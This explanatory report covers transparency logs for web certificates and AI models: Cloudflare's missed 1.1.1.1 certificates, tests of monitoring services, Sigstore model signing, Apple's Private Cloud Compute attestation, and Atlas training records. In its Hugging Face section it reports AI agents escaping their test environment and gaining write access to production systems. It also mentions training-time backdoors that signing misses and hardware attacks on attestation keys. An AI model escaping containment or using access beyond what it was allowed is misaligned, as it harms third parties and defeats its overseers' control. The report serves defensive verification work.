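Fina wrote that staff had made an error when entering the addresses, and that "as such" the certificates had ended up in the public logs. Cloudflare replied that the error was signing a certificate for somebody else's address with the keys Fina uses for real customers, not publishing test certificates. An authority that regards publication as the mistake might try to prevent a repeat by publishing less.

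Google's 2026 rule requiring certificate authorities to log their certificates would not have closed the gap, because it applies only to authorities that Chrome trusts. Cloudflare urged everyone who maintains a list of trusted authorities to require logging, and suggested that DNS software require it too, as browsers do.

The logs also could not show what had happened to the private keys. Fina said that the keys had never left its own controlled systems and that it had destroyed them before it revoked the certificates. Cloudflare had no way to verify this. A certificate contains only the public key, so the log entry looks the same whether Fina destroyed the private key or somebody copied it. Cloudflare searched past routing records for signs that anybody had diverted traffic meant for 1.1.1.1 and found none. But it could not have seen an attacker between a user and the resolver, for example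 on the user's own network, so it could say only that it had no evidence of misuse.

### Filtering out the routine alerts

Cloudflare promised to extend its alerts to IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1, revise how it sorts incoming reports, bring logging checks to software other than browsers, and build its own search page for logged certificates. It announced a public dashboard of certificate data later that month. The noisy alerts took longer to fix, and Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) dates the new version of its monitoring service to 13 August 2026.

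The service emails owners when a certificate for their domain appears in a log, and more than 650,000 customer domains use it. Yang and Nakarikanti explain in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that most of the unneeded alerts were about certificates Cloudflare itself had obtained for its customers. Each one can renew up to about six times a year, and every renewal set off an alert. One customer switched the alerts off on all their sites and said, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." The problem would have grown, because certificates will be limited to 47 days by 2029.

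Cloudflare knew which certificates it had ordered, but its ordering system did not share this information with its alert system. The alert system already computed a fingerprint of each logged certificate's contents. The ordering system never received the precertificate, which is logged first, so an alert might go out before the ordering system could record a matching fingerprint.

The engineers solved this by matching certificates by public key. Cloudflare creates a new key pair for each order, and the ordering system now saves the SHA-256 hash of the public key before it contacts the authority. When a certificate appears in a log, the alert system hashes its public key and alerts the owner only if that hash is not among the saved ones. A forger gains little from copying one of Cloudflare's public keys into a false certificate, because using the certificate requires the private key.

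This filter depends on Cloudflare's own records. An intruder who could add a hash to them could silence the alert for a rogue certificate, much as the DigiNotar intruder controlled the servers that held the evidence. The filter is still much better than alerts that nobody reads.

The announcement deals with noise and does not mention numerical addresses. The service also has limits that a filter cannot fix. According to Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring*, alerts are off by default and do not cover lookalike names such as cloudf1are.com, which has the digit 1 in place of the letter l.

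### How much other monitors miss

Most owners could not read the logs themselves, so they depend on monitoring services. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* that in 2018 even the smallest set of logs a monitor had to follow grew by about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. They also tested five monitoring services on 6,000 websites, and none returned every valid certificate for all of the sites.

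In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested six services by asking each about the same 3,996 domains for 52 days in early 2020. They had no complete list of certificates to check the answers against, so they pooled the answers, removed irrelevant certificates, and counted what each service had left out. The pool contained 964,050 certificates. This method could not count certificates that all six services missed, so the true gaps may have been larger.

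| Monitor | Missing from at least one answer | Missing from every answer | Time to find nearly all new certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | None | 6 days |
| Google Monitor | 9.9% | 2.1% | 2 days |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% | 15 days |
| SSLMate Spotter | 32.2% | None | 2 days |
| Entrust Search | 64.5% | 53.7% | 34 days |
| Facebook Monitor | 65.7% | 39.9% | 4 days |

The first column of percentages makes some services look worse than they were. Nearly four fifths of SSLMate's gaps came from internal errors, which it reported to the user. All of crt.sh's gaps were delays. Entrust returned at most 5,000 certificates per search, which explains three quarters of its gaps, all for 22 domains with very many certificates. Facebook's service lost certificates between pages of long search results. A domain owner with few certificates would have run into fewer of these problems.

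An attacker could have exploited some of the other faults. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so an owner who searched for a name in lowercase would have missed a rogue certificate that spelled it with a few capitals. Cloudflare's failure to detect certificates for numerical addresses was a similar fault, since both systems were built for ordinary certificates and could overlook unusual ones.

Log operators usually add a certificate within minutes, so nearly all the delay between issue and discovery comes from monitoring. A 34-day delay would cover most of the life of a 47-day certificate.

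These figures are from 2020, and the services have changed since. Google's service has closed. Facebook fixed its paging fault after Sun and colleagues reported it, but then limited each search to the 10,000 oldest certificates, so a search for microsoft.com returned only expired ones.

Owners cannot detect such gaps from one monitor's answers. Sun and colleagues propose that owners or other interested parties run a "watcher", a program that sends the same query to several monitors and compares the results. Their prototype downloaded about 1.2 megabytes and took under three minutes per domain. The signed receipts that Treitz proposes would also let monitors check one another.

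### What the readers of a log need

Any log, including one for AI models, is useful only if somebody knows what should be in it, has a reason to look, and can act on what they find.

The 1.1.1.1 certificates were unusually easy to recognise as false. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, a message to Mozilla's public mailing list on 3 September, argued that nobody applying for them was likely to have proved control of such a well-known address. The next day, other people on the list went through Fina's other certificates and found names containing spaces and addresses that exist only inside private networks, which are wrong whoever applied for them. Andrew Ayer told the list that Christopher Kunz had pointed out, on a social network, a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. Ayer called it "presumably" improper; an outsider could not know for certain whether Oracle had agreed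 to it. One participant noted that many more certificates contained numerical addresses but did not check who owned each of them. Outsiders can catch malformed entries, but to judge a well-formed one they usually need information from the address's owner. Cloudflare's new filter works because it has that information, a list of what Cloudflare ordered, in a form that a program can check.

The faults in Fina's other certificates had been public as well, but people apparently searched for them only after the 1.1.1.1 case drew attention to Fina. Cloudflare had the strongest reason of anyone to look for false certificates for its own address and still missed them for eighteen months, which shows that a motive is not enough when looking is tedious and almost always turns up nothing.

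Only the issuing authority can revoke a certificate, so Cloudflare could only contact Fina and Microsoft. Microsoft began blocking the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare's first message, while Fina took about 18 hours and a second message to start revoking those that were still valid. Perincic's preliminary report for Fina, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, says that Fina learned of the problem from Microsoft's programme for trusted authorities and does not credit Cloudflare. Fina had far more to lose from ignoring Microsoft than from ignoring Cloudflare, because Microsoft decides whether Windows trusts Fina's certificates.

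## Sigstore and signed AI models

A person who downloads an AI model, like a person who visits a website, cannot see whether it really comes from the organisation whose name is on it. Publishers of open models, whose weights anyone may copy, mostly distribute them through model hubs such as Hugging Face and Google's Kaggle. The hub can replace a publisher's files, and so can anyone who steals the publisher's login. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers found more than a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face and 1,681 leaked access tokens for accounts there, and that attackers have uploaded models under names that imitate well-known organisations.

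Digital signatures would help, but few publishers use them. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with a personal key, and studies from 2023 and 2024 found such signatures on fewer than 2% of its models. The Python Package Index, the main source of add-on software for the Python language, dropped a similar scheme because few developers used it and many signatures could not be verified. The owner of a personal key has to guard it for years, and anyone who steals it can sign with it until somebody notices.

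Sigstore is an open-source project that lets developers sign files without keeping a key. It began after attackers in 2020 hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues certificates that last a few minutes, and its transparency log, Rekor, records what people signed with them.

### One model release, step by step

An AI model can consist of several files, such as the weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. A laboratory can sign them together with model-signing, a free program built on Sigstore. The program hashes every file, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that signing each file separately would be weaker,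 because somebody could combine correctly signed files that were never meant to work together.

Next the engineer logs in to an account at an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft. The provider issues an identity token, a signed statement that the engineer controls that account. The program creates a new key pair and sends Fulcio the token, the public key, and a signature proving that it holds the private key. Fulcio returns a certificate that ties the public key to the account and typically expires after ten minutes.

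The program signs the manifest with the private key and submits the signature, the certificate and a hash of the signed data to Rekor. Rekor adds an entry to its Merkle tree and returns an inclusion proof. The engineer no longer needs the private key. The program packs the manifest, the signature, the certificate and the proof into one file, called a bundle, which the laboratory publishes next to the model.

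A user who downloads a model and its signature bundle can check them offline. The user's program hashes the model's files and compares the results with the manifest. It then checks the manifest's signature with the public key in the certificate, checks that Fulcio issued the certificate to the expected account, and uses the inclusion proof to confirm that the signature is in Rekor. In Red Hat's demonstration with one of IBM's Granite models, deleting the configuration file causes the program to report a signature mismatch.

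The certificate expires after ten minutes, so a user who checks the model a year later needs evidence that the engineer signed it within that time. Without that evidence, anyone who later obtained the private key could sign a model and have the signature accepted. The first version of the Rekor log recorded the time. According to NVIDIA's documentation, entries in the second version carry no timestamp, so the time has to come from another source, such as a separate timestamping service.

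The user also has to know which account to expect, because anyone can sign any file. IBM tells users of its signed Granite models to check for the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com, as confirmed by IBM's login service. In Red Hat's demonstration, the reader downloads IBM's model, signs it with their own account, and sees "Verification succeeded" when checking against that account. This result shows that the reader vouched for the files, but not who made them.

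With Sigstore, a laboratory has to guard its engineers' accounts instead of a signing key. An attacker who takes over an engineer's account can get a valid certificate from Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. The laboratory can detect the misuse from the entry in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, if somebody reads it.

### Hashing two terabytes

The largest open models take up terabytes, and SHA-256 reads a file from beginning to end, with each step depending on the one before. Extra processors do not speed it up. The model-signing program therefore cuts a large file into chunks *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, by default of one gigabyte each, hashes the chunks in parallel, and then hashes the list of results:

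*H*(*H*(*C*₁) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*C*ₙ))

The symbol ‖ means joining the hashes end to end. This is a Merkle tree with only two levels. The user has to split the file into the same size chunks as the publisher, because a different size produces a different final hash.

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the program on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. The last column below is the model's size divided by the hashing time.

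| Model | Size (GB) | Hashing (s) | Hashing, signing and logging (s) | GB hashed per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 1.05 | 1.48 | 29 |
| gemma-7b | 48 | 1.73 | 2.23 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 | 167.36 | 168.26 | 1.6 |
| falcon-180B | 334 | 266.03 | 266.81 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 | 1,940.62 | 1,941.23 | 1.2 |

Signing Llama-3.1-405B, then among the largest open models, took about 32 minutes, and all but 0.6 seconds of that was spent hashing. Creating the signature and the log entry took less than a second for every model in the table, most of it spent waiting for Rekor.

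Hashing speed drops sharply between model sizes of 48 and 263 gigabytes. Smaller models fit into the server's memory, where the processors can work on many chunks at once. Larger ones must be read from disk, which parallel hashing cannot speed up. The researchers therefore expect that a different hash function would make little difference. Even so, hashing a one-terabyte file took 13 minutes on the same server, a modest 19% on top of the 69 minutes needed to save it to disk.

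Verification adds about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time because the user's program does not need to contact Rekor. But the user has to hash the files too, so checking all of Llama-3.1-405B on the same server would also take about half an hour. Hubs often store one model in several formats, and the manifest lists each file separately, so a user can check only the files they need.

### What the log adds to the signature

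Users can see from a signature which account signed the model, and the account's owner can learn from the log that somebody used the account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced the program's first stable version, presents this as a way to keep a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. As with web certificates, the log would not stop the insider, and the company would learn of the release only if it monitored Rekor.

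The tools for monitoring signatures are less mature than those for web certificates. The security firm Trail of Bits was still preparing rekor-monitor, a program that alerts developers to new signatures in their name, for production use in December 2025, according to its *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025). Monitoring model signatures should be easier than the certificate monitoring that Cloudflare failed at with 1.1.1.1, because a laboratory that releases a dozen models a year would get a dozen alerts and could check them against its own list of releases.

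Sigstore's verification check also rejects unlogged signatures, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates. If an attacker obtains a certificate from Fulcio but sends nothing to Rekor, the check fails. This only affects people who run the check, though. Publishers can ignore Sigstore without penalty when hubs accept unsigned models and users run them.

Google, which helped develop the program, claims that the public log makes split-view attacks impossible, "so any user would get the exact same model." That claim is too strong for two reasons. First, a log without witnesses or gossip is open to split views. NVIDIA's documentation describes witnessing as a built-in feature of the second version of Rekor, which should make that attack much harder. Second, a publisher could sign two different files as the same version of a model, log both signatures, and send one of the files only to a chosen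 customer. Each recipient's check would succeed because it confirms that their file's signature is in the log and does not look for others. Both entries would be public, so a monitor that knew how many files to expect could notice the extra one.

According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new Rekor also stores its tree in tiles, the cheaper design that certificate logs moved to in 2025. The operators start a new log each year and keep the old ones as read-only files.

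### Who signs models

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, the hub for its own software, since March 2025. It uses the OpenSSF Model Signing format, named after the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as the work of several companies, including Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer.

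The format does not require a log. A publisher can sign with Sigstore, an ordinary certificate, or a bare key, and the version of the program on PyPI's *Model Signing* page also accepts keys held in hardware devices. NVIDIA signs with its own private key and instructs users to check the signature against a certificate from its website, without using a public log. If a thief used a copy of the key to sign a false model, NVIDIA would have no public record of the signature. Users who download the model, signature and certificate from NVIDIA for the first time also have to trust that no intruder has replaced all three.

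The "Signed" badge in the catalogue can also mislead. In NVIDIA's illustration, it appears on a 131-gigabyte copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy. A user would need a signature or hash from Meta to check whether it matches what Meta released.

Google's Kaggle tried combining signing with a transparency log in a prototype described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Authors upload models as usual, and the hub signs each one automatically through Sigstore, using the author's Kaggle account as the identity. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records every signature. OpenSSF presents the prototype as an experiment and a blueprint for other hubs. IBM signs some Granite models through Sigstore but still calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses.

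Hugging Face matters most because it hosts so many open models. According to Sigstore's announcement, its developers designed the program so that hubs such as Hugging Face could check signatures on upload or sign unsigned models, but the announcement describes this as a possibility, not an existing service. Publishers can already put a Sigstore bundle next to their model files, as IBM does with Granite. The figure of under 2% predates the program and counts the older kind of signature, so it is a baseline and doesn't measure how many models have a Sigstore bundle today.

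The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group with contributors from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM, approved guidance in September 2025 that recommends the OpenSSF format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises publishers to sign as early as possible, ideally when training ends, because an insider could alter the model between training and release. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature does not protect against such tampering. CoSAI also recommends that users check a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it, and that they set rules about whose signatures they accept. A company that enforced such rules would do for models what browsers do for web certificates, but only within its own systems.

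### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and got into Hugging Face's production systems. Model signing addresses this kind of threat, in which an intruder gets inside the hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July, reported no evidence that the intruders had tampered with public models, datasets or applications. Hugging Face had also checked its own software packages and found them clean, but was still investigating whether the intruders had reached customers' data.

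A fuller report followed on 27 July. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents had obtained write permissions, but the company found no unauthorised change to its code and no unauthorised package that had reached users. As the article notes, this does not prove that nobody could have altered anything.

These findings come from the hub's own investigation, which outside specialists supported. A person who downloaded an unsigned model that week has little other evidence to rely on. If the publisher had signed the model with an account or key that Hugging Face did not control, the user could have hashed the files and checked them against the signature without relying on the hub's records. DigiNotar's investigators lacked this kind of independent evidence.

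Signing removes the risk of a malicious or compromised hub "completely", as CoSAI claims, only if the hub has no part in signing. In Kaggle's prototype, the hub confirms the author's identity and signs during the upload, so an intruder with enough control over the hub could have a false model signed in an author's name. A thief with a stolen access token might get the same result by uploading a file. Rekor would record both signatures, and an author who monitored the log could notice them. But authors who want a signature independent of the hub have to sign the model themselves before uploading it, which is the work the prototype was meant to spare them.

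### What a signature does not cover

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim reports something else about it, such as a test score. In each case, the signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since. Users can check an integrity claim by hashing the model's files, but they have to trust the signer for the other two. CoSAI recommends that users who discover a false claim trust that signer less in future, but this only works if someone discovers the false claim.

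An integrity signature does not show how the developer trained the model or how the model behaves. CoSAI notes that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Google's argument for signing during training depends on nobody having compromised the training systems. If an attacker planted a hidden behaviour during training, the laboratory would unknowingly sign the flawed model, and every signature check would succeed.

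A model's signature also does not apply to modified versions of the model. Google describes a typical application as the work of three teams, often at different companies. One trains a large general model, another fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task), and a third builds it into a product. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the result has a new hash and the original signature does not match it. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, has the same effect, even though the model behaves much as before.

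Under CoSAI's approach, each company that modifies a model signs its own version and states which signed model it started from. This is the second of CoSAI's three maturity levels. At the first, publishers sign only the files, and at the third they add structured statements about the model's training and properties, which software can check against a policy. An investigator can use the links between signed models to trace a flawed model to the models derived from it. But each link is a claim by the company that made the derived model, and comparing hashes cannot confirm it. A company that wanted to hide where its model came from could leave the link out.

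Hashes alone would be of limited use to a government enforcing restrictions on AI models. Suppose an agreement restricted a particular open model and published its hash. Inspectors could recognise an exact copy on a seized disk, but the hash would no longer match if someone had changed a single number in the weights. Hashes work well when the holder wants to prove that a model is the approved one, but badly when the holder wants to conceal a forbidden one.

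Many people use AI models through a website or an app and never receive the model files. They have nothing to hash, so a signature would not tell them which model is answering. To verify that, they need attestation, which Apple has combined with a public log for its Private Cloud Compute servers.

### Commitments to training data

Signing a model does not show what data the developer trained it on. Copyright holders want to know whether a model was trained on their work, but developers usually keep their training data secret. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that the developer commit to the whole dataset with one short value and later answer questions about single items, with proofs that reveal nothing else about the data.

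An ordinary Merkle tree can prove that an item is in the set but not that it is absent. The design therefore gives every possible item only one place in the tree where it can appear, determined by the item's contents. To prove that an item is absent, the developer shows where the path to its place ends before reaching it.

This basic version leaks information in two ways. An entry's position reveals something about its contents, and each proof contains hashes of neighbouring entries, whose contents an outsider could try to guess. To hide the positions, the developer uses a verifiable random function (VRF), which only the holder of a secret key *sk* can compute, but whose results anyone can check with the matching public key. The place of an item *D* is *d* = *H*(VRF(*sk*, *D*)). Each input has only one valid result, so the developer cannot claim that the item belongs somewhere else. To protect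 the neighbours, the tree stores a salted commitment *H*(*D*, *r*) instead of a plain hash, with a fresh random number *r* for each entry.

Suppose a newspaper asks whether an article was in the data. The developer computes the article's place, proves that the place is correct, and sends an inclusion proof or a proof of absence. The newspaper checks the proofs against the published root and public key. It learns whether that article was in the data and nothing about other publishers' articles.

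The method takes little computing time. With software written for WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys, Meiklejohn and colleagues needed 96 seconds to build a tree of 100 million entries, and tens of microseconds to produce or check a proof. At that rate ten billion entries would take under three hours, but a set that size would not fit in memory, and they did not test the slower storage it would need. They suggest the method would also suit small datasets. For example, a company that fine-tunes an image model on a few hundred pictures could prove that it added no copyrighted ones and leave questions about the original model to its developer.

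The answers depend on how an item is defined. If the developer entered whole datasets as single items, the tree could not be used to check for one article. An item's place depends on its exact contents, so a copy of the article with an extra space or a missing headline would have a different place. A developer could therefore truthfully prove that the newspaper's version was absent after training on a nearly identical one. To make the answers useful, both sides would have to agree beforehand on how to clean and divide the text.

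Meiklejohn and colleagues also acknowledge the larger problem that nothing proves the developer trained on the data it committed to. It could leave the pirated books out of the tree, train on them anyway, and produce valid proofs that the tree did not contain them. Publishing the commitment in a log would fix its date, so the developer could not substitute a more favorable tree after a lawsuit began.

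They mention three ways to close the gap. The developer could show its data and a transcript of the training run to a regulator that it trusts with its secrets, but this would again rely on a trusted intermediary. It could publish a zero-knowledge proof of the training, but no such system had been shown to handle large models at a reasonable cost when they wrote. Or it could train inside protected hardware that computes the commitment and attests to it. Atlas, a research prototype that also records its entries in Rekor, takes a related approach.

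## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: a public log of AI server software

Private Cloud Compute handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, when a task is too demanding for the device. An iPhone encrypts each request so that only particular servers can read it, and it accepts only servers that attest to running software listed in a public append-only log. This lets the phone check which software will handle the request, although the user still has no files to hash.

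Apple designed the system for privacy. A server has to read a request to answer it, so the user depends on the server's software to delete the request afterwards. Apple points out in its June 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, that a new version of an ordinary cloud service might start storing such data without outsiders being able to tell. The log lets outsiders identify and examine the software on which Apple's privacy promise depends.

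### From the phone to the server

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) used reverse engineering of Apple's software to show that an iPhone summarises long emails in the cloud but proofreads text on the device. The phone chooses where to run each task without telling the user, and no setting keeps everything local.

The phone must first show that it may use the service without revealing its owner's identity. Apple's identity service gives the phone a long-lived token using a blind signature, a method in which the signer approves a token without seeing it and so cannot recognise it later. The phone exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens and uses one for each request. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Apple.

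The phone then receives a list of servers that are probably free, and checks two things about each one:

1. The server must have a valid certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware. The certificate covers a key held in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside the server's chip.
2. The server's attestation must contain measurements, meaning hashes of its software, that match a release in the public log.

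The phone encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key separately for each server that passed the check. A server running unlisted software gets no usable key, so it cannot read the request. If Apple installed unlisted software on all its servers, the cloud features would stop working for everyone whose device makes the check.

### Why refusal works here

This is the same kind of enforcement that browsers apply to web certificates. The iPhone is stricter than Chrome in one respect, because it requires a release to be in the log already, while Chrome accepts a log operator's promise to add a certificate. If Apple left a release out of the log, its own service would fail immediately.

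Phones reject unlisted servers, but this solves the completeness problem only for the servers that phones connect to. If Apple ran unlisted software on other machines for its own staff, the phones' check would not detect it. A government could use the same method for hosted AI by giving its offices an app that rejects unlisted servers, but it would learn nothing about the models that the developer runs in-house.

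The main difference from web certificates is in who holds the roles.

| Role | Web certificates | Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Submits entries | Certificate authorities | Apple |
| Runs the log | Several operators, chosen by browser makers | Apple |
| Refuses unlisted items | Browsers | Apple's devices |
| Reads the entries | Site owners and monitoring services | Security researchers |

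Apple forbids certificate log operators from showing conflicting versions of a log to different parties. Its own log needs the same protection, but its announcements describe no independent witness. When Apple opened the system to researchers in October 2024, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* welcomed the release and asked the company to add witness countersignatures. Without them, Apple could in principle show a rogue release to some phones and hide it from researchers.

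Apple has made it hard to target a particular person with such an attack. The load balancer, which assigns requests to servers, has no information about who sent them, so it cannot steer one user's requests to a doctored server. Only a few servers can read each request, which limits what a single compromised server can see. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called this a really interesting idea that nobody had applied to machine learning before. But Apple also writes the phone's operating system, and a version that skipped the log check would defeat the whole arrangement. To rule that out, outsiders have to examine the phone's software as well as the server's.

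### What the log covers

Apple has committed to logging the measurements of "all code" that runs on the servers. Every program must appear on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server, and the Secure Enclave loads the list so that it cannot be changed later. The servers have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to run commands on a distant machine, and cannot load extra software while running.

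Each log entry represents one release of this software. A 2026 table of contents for Apple's security guide, captured by ConductAtlas, refers to constructing each release from the ticket that authorises a server to start up. "Canonicalization" puts the ticket into a standard form, presumably so that the same software gives the same value on every server.

The hash alone doesn't show researchers what the software does. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. Apple can therefore use a release for weeks before outsiders can study it, but the entry commits Apple to a specific file. If Apple later published a different file, the hash would not match. If it never published the file, the unexplained entry would remain in the log.

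It is less clear whether the logged value also covers the model's weights, because Apple's commitment to publish measurements mentions only code. Apple says the weights have the same protection against tampering as the code, so a server should detect altered ones. The phone's request specifies the model by name, but the weights can change while the name stays the same.

Dittmar and colleagues ran into this question when they tested the model between December 2025 and early March 2026. The model is not openly accessible, and news of a new one came in January. To check that the model had stayed the same, they repeated some of their earlier questions and compared the answers. The answers had not changed, so they concluded that the model hadn't either. If each log entry contained a hash of the weights, comparing two entries would have shown whether the model had changed. An AI agreement would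 have to require such a hash if its parties need to know whether the model in service is the one that inspectors tested, since the same software can run a safe model or a dangerous one.

### What researchers can inspect

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that run on a Mac with an Apple chip and 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use them to list the logged releases, check that the log is consistent, download the software and start a release in a virtual machine that simulates a server. The software needs only minor modifications to run this way, and the simulated server answers requests with demonstration models. Apple pays up to $100,000 for getting a server to run unattested code and up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes control of one.

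Apple has also published the source code of some components, including the program that checks attestations on the user's device. But Dittmar and colleagues point out that the builds are not reproducible, meaning that outsiders cannot compile the source code and get a file whose hash matches the one Apple logged. To find out what a logged release does, researchers must work backwards from the compiled program, which is much slower than reading source code.

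Their experiments showed that Apple's published source code and documentation were an unreliable guide to the live service. When they overwrote the long-lived token's signature with zeros, the servers still answered requests, although the published source code checks that signature. They also used the same one-time token two to five times, and swapped tokens between two Macs without any error, which contradicts Apple's documentation. None of this exposed anybody's requests, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token.

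In these experiments, Dittmar and colleagues tampered with tokens but did not test whether a phone would refuse a server running unlisted software. They did identify the program on the device that validates attestations, and they confirmed that Apple's devices use the protocol.

### WhatsApp and Google

Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, also relies on protected hardware and attestation. According to Meta, the user's phone compares the server's measurements with a ledger held by a third party, which would make it harder for Meta to show different versions of the ledger to different users.

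An outside ledger cannot reveal changes to anything the measurements leave out. According to flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post, Trail of Bits audited the WhatsApp system in 2025 and rated eight findings as high severity. Each was a way to pass attestation with an incomplete measurement. For example, if a server reads a settings file that the hardware does not measure, somebody can change the file and the server's behaviour while its hash still matches the ledger. The post also says that the WhatsApp builds were not reproducible either.

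Google announced its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. The phone again checks an attestation before it sends data. Google supplies the phone's operating system, the AI chips and the data centres, so its users, much like Apple's, rely on one company for both the software that does the check and the servers being checked.

### Servers that Apple does not build

Until 2026, all Private Cloud Compute servers used chips designed by Apple. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding tasks would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Apple still approves all the software, and its devices trust no other software. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

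A second append-only record in the new arrangement lists every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation must also rely on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's product should not be enough to make a phone accept a false attestation. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google have also made the software underneath the protected virtual machines open source.

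Having two vendors protects users against a mistake or a dishonest employee at one of them. It gives a foreign government less protection, because Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies subject to the same authorities.

### Attacks on the hardware

All of the phone's checks depend on keys inside the server's chip. An attacker who extracts such a key can sign an attestation that lists approved software while the server runs something else. The log would still be accurate and the attested measurements would match it, so the phone would send its request.

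Apple's threat model includes an attacker who has physical access to a server and can subvert some of its hardware protections. Its defence is partly manual. Apple photographs the components at high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and inspects it again on arrival, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of how it prepares servers for use. The cryptographic checks depend on the work of the observer and the auditors, who are trusted intermediaries of the traditional kind.

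Researchers have demonstrated this danger on the kind of hardware that Apple now uses at Google. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to recover the keys that Intel's protected hardware uses to sign attestations. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. A thief would struggle to get both, but the owner of a data centre already has them. Under an international agreement, that owner may be the party whose claims the attestation is supposed to verify.

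## Recording a training run: Atlas and weight snapshots on chips

Apple's log and attestations let a phone check which software will handle its request. They don't show how the developer trained the model, and neither does the finished model, so evidence about training has to come from a record made during the run.

Ordinary software sometimes has reproducible builds, but training rarely produces the same file twice. Chips round after every addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so the differences accumulate, and two runs with identical code and data end with different weights and different hashes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) concludes that the hash of a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights,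 cannot show whether the developer produced that checkpoint by the procedure they describe.

Researchers can remove this noise in some cases. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained in higher precision than they needed, rounded after intermediate steps, and shared rounding decisions with the auditor. They got exact matches across three types of NVIDIA chip, but only on models of 23 and 117 million parameters. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replay of 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

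Exact replay still needs a record, because the auditor must start from the weights, data and settings that the developer had at that step, and these are gone unless the developer saved them. Repeating a whole run takes as much computing power as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that did this routinely would use as much computing power on audits as all AI developers combined.

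### Atlas: a signed record for each stage

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system from Intel Labs that makes the record automatically. They had outsourced work in mind, where one company owns the data and another runs the computers. Suppose a hospital hires a cloud company to fine-tune a language model on its documents. Atlas would record the job as follows:

1. A program that runs beside the training software hashes everything that goes in, including the documents, the starting model and the settings.
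2. The training software runs inside protected hardware, which attests to the software and keeps the cloud company's staff from reading or altering the work. The program beside it tracks changes to the weights and settings.
3. When training ends, the program hashes the new model and signs a record of all the hashes with a key from the protected hardware.
4. The record includes the hash of the earlier record for each input, so the records form a chain from the raw data to the finished model.
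5. The program submits the record to an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which accepts it only if the signature and attestation are valid.

The log also stores the expected hashes of approved data, models and system components. A verifier, such as the hospital or a regulator, checks that the right parties signed the records and that the hashes match the expected ones. It then checks the attestations and follows the chain back as far as its own rules require.

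In Atlas, the signature comes from the hardware that ran the training, so users do not have to trust the company's claim about which data it used. This would help close the gap that Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge in their commitments to training data.

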